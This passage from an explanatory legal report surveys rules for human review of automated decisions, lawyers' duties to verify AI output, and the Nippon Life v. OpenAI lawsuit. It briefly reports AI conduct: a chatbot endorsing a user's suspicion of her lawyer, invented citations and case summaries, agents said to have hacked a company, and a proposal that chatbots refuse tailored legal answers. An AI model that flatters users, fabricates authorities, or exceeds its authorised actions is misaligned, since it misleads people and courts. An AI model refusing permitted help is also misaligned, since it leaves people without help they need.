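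The same section of the Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an official could have looked at a recommendation but never did, the decision would still fall outside that definition. For everyone else, Parliament made the test human involvement in the decision, and an unused opportunity is unlikely to meet it.

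### California describes the reviewer's work

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology are more specific. They cover for-profit businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law, broadly those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or with personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about a loan, a home, a job, a place at school or healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

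An article in the National Law Review lists three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If she meets all three, the technology has not replaced her and the rules do not apply.

Otherwise the business has to give notice before using the technology, answer questions about how it reached a decision and, in most cases, let people opt out. According to Loeb & Loeb's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2025), the notice must cover whether a human will review the output or can override it. A business can replace some opt-outs with an appeal to a person. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* says that the appeal reviewer must understand the output and be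 able to change the decision, and that the oversight must be "substantive and documented".

According to a second National Law Review article, fairly senior staff will probably do the reviews, because the reviewer needs real authority. But a senior manager with the power to overrule the system may have less time than a junior colleague to read the file. California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules, with penalties of roughly $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if it is intentional. A penalty for one applicant is small, but penalties could add up to a large sum for a lender that handles 50,000 applicants.

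### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

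The high-risk list in Annex III of the Act includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, score creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or help judges research and interpret the law. A system that only prepares material for a person's assessment can fall outside the list, unless it profiles people. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, but a match from certain remote biometric identification systems generally needs confirmation from two people before anyone acts on it.

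None of these oversight duties applies yet. Most were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. For high-risk AI that falls under the product-safety laws in the Act's Annex I, the date is August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

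The postponement matters more for human review than any change of wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises the amendments as later deadlines, a ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate or child abuse material, and lighter paperwork for smaller firms. The amendments did soften a general duty to train staff, so organisations that once had to ensure employees who work with AI understood it well enough now need only take measures to support their learning. A separate provision sets the stricter requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

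Once the duties apply, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Member states again decide to what extent public authorities can be fined.

### US federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum treats an agency's AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on matters such as a person's civil rights or access to housing, credit or government services. The system stays in this category even if a person reviews its output or merely signs off on it.

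Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI systems or stop using them. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, training for operators, human oversight with the ability to intervene, and a way for people to appeal. The same practices apply to every high-impact system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. Canada's federal government instead scales its requirements to a system's impact level.

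The memorandum sets no fines and gives members of the public no new right to sue. It is also easier to change than a statute, because a later White House could replace it without an act of Congress. It replaced one that the previous administration had issued a year earlier, so an agency should confirm which version is current before relying on it.

### Five elements of a review

The table compares what each set of rules requires of the reviewer. The GDPR row includes the 2018 guidelines.

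| Rules | Competence | Information | Authority | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Competent to change the decision | All relevant data | Can change the decision | No minimum | Degree of human involvement, in the privacy impact assessment |
| UK 2025 Act | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied by "meaningful" | Implied by "meaningful" | No minimum | No specific duty to log each review |
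| California | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Can make or change the decision | No minimum | Documented oversight, on Lowenstein Sandler's reading |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Can disregard, reverse or stop | No minimum | Automatic system logs, which users keep for at least six months |
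| US memorandum M-25-21 | Training for operators | Enough to interpret the output | Can intervene | No minimum | Impact assessment |

None of the five sets a minimum time, which is reasonable because a fixed ten minutes would be too long for a simple renewal and too short for a disputed disability claim. But time is the easiest element for an employer to cut. An employer can give a qualified reviewer the full file and the power to overrule the system, but still assign her more cases than she has time to read.

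Records are also weak evidence of a real review. A system log may show that the reviewer clicked "confirm" at 10:14 but not whether she opened the claimant's documents. If the claimant later argues that nobody really looked at her case, the organisation may have no evidence either way.

### Two hundred decisions in a morning

Suppose a benefits officer works from nine to one o'clock without a break and confirms 200 AI recommendations, changing none of them. She has spent an average of 72 seconds on each.

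She could have reviewed every case properly and still changed nothing. If the system made a detectable mistake in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer would have about a 13% chance of finding nothing to correct in a batch of 200. If it made mistakes in 5% of cases, the chance would be less than one in 25,000. The agency therefore needs to know how accurate the system is before it can interpret her record.

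The 72 seconds are harder to justify. They might be enough to confirm that a claimant's income is below a fixed limit if the payslip is on the screen, but not to read a tenancy agreement, bank statements and a letter about a change in the household. If the system has missed a dependent child, the recommendation will look complete, and the officer will find the error only by opening the file.

**Under the GDPR**, an agency in an EU country would struggle to show that the officer's review was more than a token one. Because she agreed with every recommendation, there would also be an argument, based on SCHUFA, that the recommendation was itself the decision. If that argument succeeded, the agency would need a law that authorised the automation and protected claimants. Without one, all 200 decisions could be unlawful, including the correct ones.

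**In the UK**, the same finding would have milder consequences for decisions based on ordinary data. The agency could lawfully automate them but would have to tell claimants and let them challenge the result. It may not have done so if it believed the officer's click counted as review. If some of the decisions relied on health records, the stricter rules for sensitive data would apply, and those decisions could be unlawful.

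**California's regulations** would not cover her, because a public agency is not a for-profit business. They would if she worked for a mortgage lender, but the lender would probably fail the test. Even if she understands the system and has the power to overrule it, she must also analyse its output and the other relevant information.

**The AI Act** will cover benefit systems from December 2027, but it would not determine whether she properly reviewed any single claim. A regulator would ask whether the developer had built in a way to override the system and whether the agency had assigned a competent person with enough support. A workload of 200 cases a morning would be good evidence that she did not have enough support. But the agency might comply by having her examine the difficult cases and leave the rest to the system, which could be a better use of four hours than confirming every case.

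**The federal memorandum** would apply if she worked for a US federal agency such as the Social Security Administration. The agency would have to train her and offer claimants an appeal even if she had read every file carefully. The memorandum would not bind a state welfare office.

The law firms' advice tends to focus on the reviewer's training and authority. In this case, the workload would determine the outcome even if both were perfect.

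### Most advice involves no decision about a person

All these rules depend on someone making a decision, and the three privacy laws require it to be about an individual. The Leeds tenant made her own decision, so these laws give her nothing to contest. Extending SCHUFA to her case would be a considerable stretch, even if the chatbot's answer played a determining role in what she did, because it would mean treating her choice about her own rent as a decision that an AI company had made about her. In SCHUFA, the score led a bank to act against an applicant.

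The AI Act's high-risk list covers AI that helps a judge interpret housing law, but not a chatbot that explains the same law to a tenant. The housing association's plan to cancel 300 boiler replacements also falls outside the list. Privacy laws on automated decisions don't apply to the plan either, because it isn't a decision about an individual.

Whether the rules cover AI advice can depend on who uses it. Suppose a letting agent gives a tenant's payment history to an AI system, which recommends starting eviction proceedings, and the agent follows such recommendations almost every time. The resulting decision about the tenant is based on her personal data and has serious consequences for her, so in England the agent would have to show meaningful human involvement or provide the statutory safeguards. If the tenant asks the same system whether her landlord can evict her, she gets no such protection,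 even though the system may apply the same rule to the same facts and make the same mistake.

Other laws, such as consumer law and negligence, may still help someone who relied on bad advice, but usually only after the harm. A duty to check the answer beforehand is more likely to come from the rules of the adviser's profession, as it does when a lawyer passes AI work to a client or a court.

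## What must a lawyer check before using AI work?

A lawyer who puts AI work into a letter, a contract or a court filing is as responsible for it as if she had written it herself. Duties that predate AI already require her to review it. She must be competent, supervise the people and tools that help her, be candid with the court and keep her client informed.

### Four duties

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, explained in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) how these duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets binding rules for its own lawyers.

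The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand an AI tool well enough to know where it is likely to fail, and to check its output accordingly. The duty of supervision falls mainly on partners and managers, who must set clear policies on which uses of AI the firm permits. The duty of candour forbids lawyers to make false statements of law or fact to a court, and requires them to correct any they have made. The duty of communication can require them to tell a client about their use of AI, for example when the client asks or when an output will influence an important decision in the case.

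The ABA's opinion says the right level of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. A lawyer who has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to read every contract in the set. Such testing does not reduce the checking required for court papers. Before filing them, the lawyer must review the analysis as well as the citations, correct errors and misleading arguments, and add missing authorities.

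*Generative AI and the Duty of Competence Conundrum* (Choi and Kalogjera-Sackellares, 2025) calls the extent of the required review an open question. *Duty of Competence & Generative AI* (2025), a law journal article, argues that a person must apply legal reasoning and judgement to the output as well as checking it for fabrications.

The most recent full statement, the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats verification as part of diligence. The association's House of Delegates approved the guidelines on 31 October. Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026) reports that one of the association's aims is to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands". Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes that the guidelines interpret existing duties and do not amend the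 state's conduct rules.

New York's courts have a binding rule, in force since 1 June 2026. According to the New York State Bar Association, lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it, but they must review each paper carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

### AI that acts as well as writes

The New York guidelines also cover the supervision of AI agents (systems authorised to act), alongside that of junior lawyers and outside vendors. An agent is harder to supervise than a drafting tool because it can act before anyone reads its work. For example, a lawyer cannot easily take back a settlement offer that an agent has already emailed to the other side.

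Florida may adopt stricter rules. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports on a draft opinion under which agents should never take depositions (sworn interviews with witnesses), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. Under the draft, lawyers should also tell clients when they are communicating with AI. In the draft's example, an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar might read her emails, record her meetings and notify the people invited. Each of these tasks carries its own risk, although "manage my calendar" sounds harmless. A committee of the Florida Bar is due to vote on the draft in December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

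### California writes the duty into statute

SB 574, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, turns much of this guidance into law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Carolino (2026) in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*. The final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 574* page, forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI but does not define delegation. The law firm Holland & Knight, whose analysis Carolino summarises, thinks AI may help with research, drafting and document review as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgement.

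A lawyer who uses AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors in material she uses. She may enter confidential information only into a system that restricts access to her and people she has authorised, which could rule out some consumer chatbots. She must also disclose her use of AI to the court for every document she submits. New York's rule requires no disclosure, so a lawyer who practises in both states will need a different routine for each.

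The test is stricter for citations in court papers. A lawyer responsible for the filing must have "personally verified" every citation in it. Holland & Knight notes that this includes citations from a paralegal, a research service or an old brief. The text refers to "an attorney responsible", so one lawyer's check may be enough for a whole team, but a paralegal's would not be.

The citation rule has gaps. It belongs to a section of the civil procedure code that excludes discovery requests and responses, the papers through which the parties obtain evidence from each other. It also applies only to lawyers, so a tenant who represents herself does not have to verify each citation, although by signing her papers she certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that her legal arguments are warranted. A court can normally impose a sanction under that section only if the filer fails to withdraw or correct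 the paper within 21 days of a formal challenge. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief might therefore avoid a fine by withdrawing it in time, though she could still face professional discipline.

California's courts had already taken a similar position without the statute. According to Shu Firm's *California’s SB 574*, the Court of Appeal in *Noland v. Land of the Free* sanctioned a lawyer over a brief with fabricated quotations and stressed that lawyers must personally read what they cite.

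### England and Wales after Ayinde

The leading English authority is a High Court judgment of June 2025, usually called *Ayinde*, on two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), reports the court's warning that sanctions could range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

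The warning did not prevent a more recent failure by a public prosecutor. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, describes a challenge to a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to continue prosecuting a child. A senior prosecutor's written record of the decision cited a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*, three times. The prosecutor said in October 2026 that she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The judges called the matter "unsatisfactory" but rejected the challenge because the legal principles in the record were not wrong.

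According to Закон і Бізнес, which cites the *Guardian*, the invented case appears to have come from an AI answer to an ordinary internet search. The CPS already required a person to check AI results, but someone who thinks she is only using a search engine can easily overlook that rule. The record was also an internal document, so a checklist for court filings might not have covered it.

### Checking one paragraph

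Suppose that the tenant in Leeds goes on withholding rent, and early in 2027 her private landlord asks the county court for possession. She owes a little under two months' rent. Her solicitor has an AI system draft the core of a defence, and it produces this paragraph, invented here for illustration:

> Under *Lee-Parker v Izzet* (1971), a tenant may withhold rent while the landlord fails to repair. The Court of Appeal applied that rule to a broken boiler in *Hartley v Dunmore Estates* (2019), and *Boston Housing Authority v Hemingway* (1973) confirms that rent depends on repair. The defendant owes less than two months' rent, so the mandatory ground for possession is unavailable and the claim must fail.

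**Does each authority exist?** The solicitor looks up all three cases in a law database and finds two. The AI system made up the third, *Hartley*. Asking the system to confirm that the case exists would prove nothing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, the lawyers gave the court what they said were copies of the decisions they had cited. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the researcher Damien Charlotin, records that ChatGPT had produced those copies too.

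The solicitor must also remove the claim that *Hartley* supported, unless she finds real authority for it. In a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases but left the statements of law in place. According to Vaquill, the court held in December 2025 that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up.

**Is it still good law?** For cases, the solicitor uses a citator, a service that lists later decisions and shows whether any of them overruled or limited the one she wants to cite. For statutes, she reads the version in force on the relevant date. The draft uses the old two-month threshold, but the three-month one now applies to this tenant. The mistake doesn't change the result here because the tenant owes less than two months' rent. If the tenant owed two and a half months' rent, the draft would concede a ground that the landlord did not have.

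**Does it support the proposition?** *Lee-Parker* is real and still cited, so it passes both earlier checks. The solicitor has to read it to discover that it concerns tenants who deduct the cost of repairs they arranged themselves. This tenant has arranged none.

**Does it apply in this court?** *Hemingway* links rent to the condition of the home, but it is a decision of the highest court in Massachusetts. An English judge does not have to follow it, and it cannot override English law on the same point.

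**What is missing?** The draft's last sentence ignores the separate ground on which a court may order possession for smaller arrears, so the claim may still succeed. The draft also omits the tenant's best argument, that the court should set damages for her weeks without heating against the rent she owes. Finding omissions takes the most knowledge, because there is nothing on the page to look up. It also matters because lawyers in England and the United States must tell a court about important law that goes against them.

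A search for fake cases would have caught one of the five mistakes. Holland & Knight suggests that "reasonable verification" in California may include checking that an authority exists, remains good law and supports the point. Those checks would have caught three of the five. The New York court rule mentions only fabricated material, but a lawyer who filed a document containing the other four mistakes could still breach her wider duties of competence and candour.

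A lawyer must check facts with the same care. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports on a filing in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony. The lawyer needed to compare the filing with the trial record, because no law database would have exposed the invented testimony.

### The record of failures

Charlotin's database is the main public record of cases in which lawyers and litigants skipped these checks. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal, not just an opponent, has found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, but he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but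 unconfirmed.

Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries, 885 from self-represented litigants and 587 from lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 carry a professional sanction, and the median among the entries with a dollar figure is $3,000.

People without lawyers account for a larger share of a British collection. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of 100 entries to litigants in person (people representing themselves) and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed incidents, and warns that inclusion does not show that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly.

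Fabricated citations are the most common error, followed by misdescribed precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers cases up to December 2025. The tools involved include products made for lawyers and the proofreading program Grammarly.

*Lnu v. Blanche*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided on 3 June 2026, shows how a lawyer's response to errors can make matters worse. Vaquill reports that the lawyers filed a motion to correct their errors but neither disclosed in it that they had used AI nor apologised. The court fined them $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years. It wrote that disclosure and an apology might have earned them a lighter penalty. It also told lawyers who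 discover such an error to alert the court and their opponents at once and disclose the error's source.

Firm policies do not reliably prevent these failures. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and more than 200 trained staff. After learning that his brief quoted passages that did not exist, he filed a correction that only deleted the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the cases. The cases were real, so a search for their names would not have revealed the errors. The court fined him $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

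A lawyer who joined late can also be held responsible. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with false authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility. The judge fined only the other two.

### Why the count is not an error rate

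Nobody knows how many filings have used AI, so the share of them with errors is unknown. The 587 entries would be about 0.3% of the total if American lawyers had filed 200,000 AI-assisted documents since 2023, but only about 0.01% if they had filed five million.

The first number is also incomplete, because an error enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. Mistakes that lawyers correct before a ruling may never appear. Invented cases are also easier to notice than misdescriptions of real ones, so the database probably misses a larger share of the misdescriptions.

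The split between the two groups does not show that self-represented litigants make more mistakes per filing, because they may use AI more often and judges may check their papers more closely. Lee says his percentages "do not establish comparative rates of error or misconduct among different groups".

Trends are a little more informative, but they have the same weakness. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and considers the total modest. Part of the decline may be due to delays in recording cases. The whole database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 counted for the fourth quarter, which suggests that older decisions were still being added. Lee, who had expected the technology to solve the problem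 by now, still considers it significant.

### How accurate is legal AI?

Controlled tests can give an error rate because the researchers know how many questions they asked. In the best-known early test, Magesh and colleagues (2025) examined research tools sold to lawyers. These tools search a collection of legal sources and draft an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives their error rates as 17% to 33%. Magesh and colleagues counted wrong answers and sources that did not support the claim, so these figures do not measure how often the tools invented cases.

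The tools have changed since then, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. In the newer tests described earlier, current models rarely invented citations but still got parts of longer legal work wrong. A lawyer is therefore less likely to find a case that doesn't exist, and most of her effort should go into the last four of the five questions.

Small error rates also add up over a brief. If each citation had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a brief with 25 citations would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Buying a specialist product does not remove the duty to check. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 appeal that Vaquill describes, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, and the court said that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

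### Does checking cancel the time saved?

AI can save a lawyer time even if she must read every authority herself, although some lawyers object that it saves them nothing. Suppose an argument with 12 authorities would take eight hours to research and write by hand. An AI system drafts it in ten minutes. The lawyer then spends 15 minutes on each authority, which takes three hours, and another hour and a half looking for what the draft left out. She still saves more than three hours because she doesn't have to do the searching and drafting. Most of the checking isn't extra work, since she would have had to read those 12 authorities anyway.

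In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), the best-known trial of AI-assisted legal work, Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students realistic tasks and randomly assigned them to use a reasoning model, an AI legal research tool or no AI. Students with either kind of AI worked faster on most tasks and generally did better work. But some who used the reasoning model handed in fabrications, so their times cannot have included a full check. A lawyer who verified everything would therefore probably save less time than the students did.

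The objection is strongest when the whole job is reading the sources. If a lawyer asks for summaries of 400 contracts and then reads all 400, she has saved very little time. The ABA's answer is to test the tool on a smaller batch first, which means accepting that a few errors will get through. That may be reasonable when a client wants a rough picture of its suppliers, but it is harder to defend if one missed clause could cause a merger to fail.

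How a lawyer charges affects who gains from the time saved. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the New York guidelines tell lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them or for time spent learning a new tool. Captain Compliance notes that they can bill for checking the AI's work. A lawyer who charges by the hour therefore passes the saving of three hours on to her client and gets paid for a careful review. A lawyer who works for a fixed fee keeps the saving, but each hour of checking reduces her profit.

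## Should the public get AI legal advice that no lawyer has approved?

A lawyer has to check an AI-written brief before filing it, but a member of the public who gets the same text from a chatbot has no such professional duty and usually has nobody to check it for her. In the United States, an unlicensed person who wrote it for her could be breaking the law. A federal court in Chicago is now considering whether the company behind a chatbot can break that law too.

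### Practising law without a licence

Unauthorised practice of law means giving legal services without the required licence. Pierga (2026) explains in *GPT, Esquire* that every American jurisdiction restricts legal practice to licensed lawyers, both to protect the public from incompetent advice and to preserve the integrity of the legal system. People may still represent themselves. Kalish (2026) writes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that this exemption covers only the litigant, so it would not protect an unlicensed friend who gave her legal advice.

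The rule has also protected lawyers from competition. Many states once let almost anyone practise, and an 1842 New Hampshire law gave the right to every citizen over 21. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court described the licence rule as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Kalish writes that by the late nineteenth century corporations were doing legal work without lawyers and had become powerful competitors. In 1917 Illinois banned corporations from selling legal services.

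In England anyone may give legal advice, but only authorised people may do certain legal work, such as conducting litigation for someone else. So a chatbot can answer the Leeds tenant's question without authorisation, but a service that ran her court case might need it.

### When does a chatbot's information become advice?

A court clerk can tell when someone moves from asking about the law in general to asking about their own case, and can decline to answer. A chatbot conversation has no such stopping point. Suppose a woman who regrets a settlement asks how a federal court can reopen a closed case. The chatbot describes Rule 60(b), which lists the permitted grounds, and so far it has given only information. She then asks whether receiving her copy of the settlement late could count as one of those grounds. Next she uploads the settlement and asks for a motion. By now the chatbot is doing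 a lawyer's work, although each request followed naturally from the one before.

In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Eran Kahana, a lawyer who writes for one of the school's blogs, draws the line where a system reaches a tailored legal conclusion about a user's situation. He would allow an assistant to compare a used car's warranty with those of thirteen other dealers, because the comparison is useful to the buyer and no lawyer would do it at a price she could afford.

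Kahana's line is easy to apply to a motion in a named case, but it can rule out the more accurate of two answers. In the earlier example of an appeal against a federal agency, a chatbot that could state only the general rule would give the wrong deadline, because finding the right one requires applying the law to the person's facts.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The woman who regretted her settlement is based on Graciela Dela Torre, whose filings led to the Chicago case. Most of what follows is the insurer's account, from the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI on 4 March 2026. Dela Torre had long-term disability cover through her employer, Nippon Express USA. Some reports wrongly call her a former employee of the insurer.

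In 2019 she claimed for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life approved the claim but stopped paying in November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

A year later she told her lawyer that she thought the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He replied four days later that there were no such errors and that the case was closed for good. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and had ChatGPT draft a motion to reopen the case.

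The motion argued that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had learned of some terms only when she received the agreement late. According to the complaint, the motion based the first argument on Rule 60(b)(3), which covers fraud or misconduct by the opposing party. The rule is real, but it does not fit an accusation against her own lawyers. A lawyer reviewing the draft would probably have caught this mistake.

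She then filed 21 more motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. When the court refused to reopen the case, she added Nippon Life to a separate lawsuit against two other companies. The insurer says she filed 44 motions and similar papers in that lawsuit, plus 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof. One paper cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that does not exist at the reference given. ChatGPT produced a summary of the case when Nippon Life's side asked about it.

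Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It relies on three legal theories:

- **Interference with a contract.** Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to breach it without justification. It argues that she described the settlement to ChatGPT, which then drafted the motion that breached it.
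- **Abuse of process.** This requires an ulterior motive and an improper use of court procedure. Nippon Life alleges that Dela Torre filed papers to punish it and that OpenAI helped her.
- **Unauthorised practice of law.** Illinois courts define legal practice broadly enough to include preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Nippon Life relies on the state's Attorney Act, which dates from the nineteenth century. Kalish thinks the 1917 ban on corporations was the more obvious choice, but Nippon Life did not use it.

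The complaint also cites an October 2025 change to OpenAI's terms as evidence that the company had knowingly allowed legal advice until then. That inference is weak, because CTV News found that the January 2025 terms already restricted tailored legal advice.

### OpenAI's answer

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no "legal knowledge or skill" to use. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, that the judge in her own cases should deal with bad arguments, and that ChatGPT could not have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require.

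Kalish objects that OpenAI contradicts itself, since in the same filing it praises ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". The two positions are partly compatible, because a book of legal forms is also useful without having any intentions. But it is hard to accept that ChatGPT uses no legal skill when GPT-5 applied a choice-of-law rule more reliably than 61 federal judges.

Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed intent, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors them. Nippon Life later cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon Life says contradicts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a program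 that predicts the next word.

The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish's article appeared. The table separates court decisions from Nippon Life's allegations.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| The 2024 settlement is valid and enforceable | The court in Dela Torre's first case decided this in February 2025 |
| Her "second thoughts" do not justify reopening the case | Decided in the same order |
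| ChatGPT endorsed her suspicion of her lawyer | Allegation |
| ChatGPT drafted the filings | Allegation, based partly on their style and on icons that match ChatGPT's output |
| The later filings had no legitimate purpose | Allegation, although *Designed to Cross* attributes it to the courts |
| OpenAI practised law or induced a breach of contract | Undecided |

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. If OpenAI loses the motion, Nippon Life will still have to prove its account. If OpenAI wins, the ruling may rest on a narrow point, such as the choice of statute, and leave the larger question open.

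Kahana thinks product liability would be a better basis for the case. A court would ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm and whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented it. He suggests that the system should refuse to give tailored legal conclusions, state which jurisdiction and court rules it does not know, and be vetted by a third party before release. His theory avoids the question of whether software can practise law. However, the refusals he wants would also have stopped the south London tenant from getting help with the rent case he won.

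### Bills against chatbots that pose as professionals

New York's best-known proposal began as something close to a ban on unapproved advice. Its earlier wording, still on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025) page, would have barred a chatbot's owner from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Senate version expressly covered the unauthorised practice of law and would let people sue.

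Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the state's bill went far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess where lawful information ended. The New York State Bar Association's AI committee supported the bill in January but worried about covering so many professions at once, from law to interior design. Its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) recommended starting with professions that most directly affect health, safety or constitutional rights.

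Senators narrowed the bill on 26 May 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would forbid operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious practitioner of a covered profession, including law. Operators could not escape liability by telling users they are talking to a machine, but they would not be liable if a user deliberately got around their safeguards. Companies that only license their technology to an operator would be exempt. The state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, and the text no longer gives individuals a right to sue.

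The bill is not law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists its last action as a referral to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, four days after the Assembly moved its own version to a third reading. If the bill does not pass by the end of the year, when New York's legislative session ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again in January.

The narrower bill would not require a lawyer to approve a chatbot's answers. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI and then gives a tenant in Buffalo bad advice about her rent is probably not impersonating anyone. Nippon Life does not allege that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer, and it quotes Dela Torre calling ChatGPT a "tool".

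Other legislatures have taken a similar approach. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that a growing number of statutes prohibit chatbots from impersonating doctors, lawyers or mental health providers. The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor professionals. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026).

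Some states have gone further in mental health and restrict the service itself. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists five new state laws in 2026, after Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025. Colorado's law prohibits AI therapy chatbots and limits how licensed therapists can use AI.

### The case for requiring a lawyer's approval

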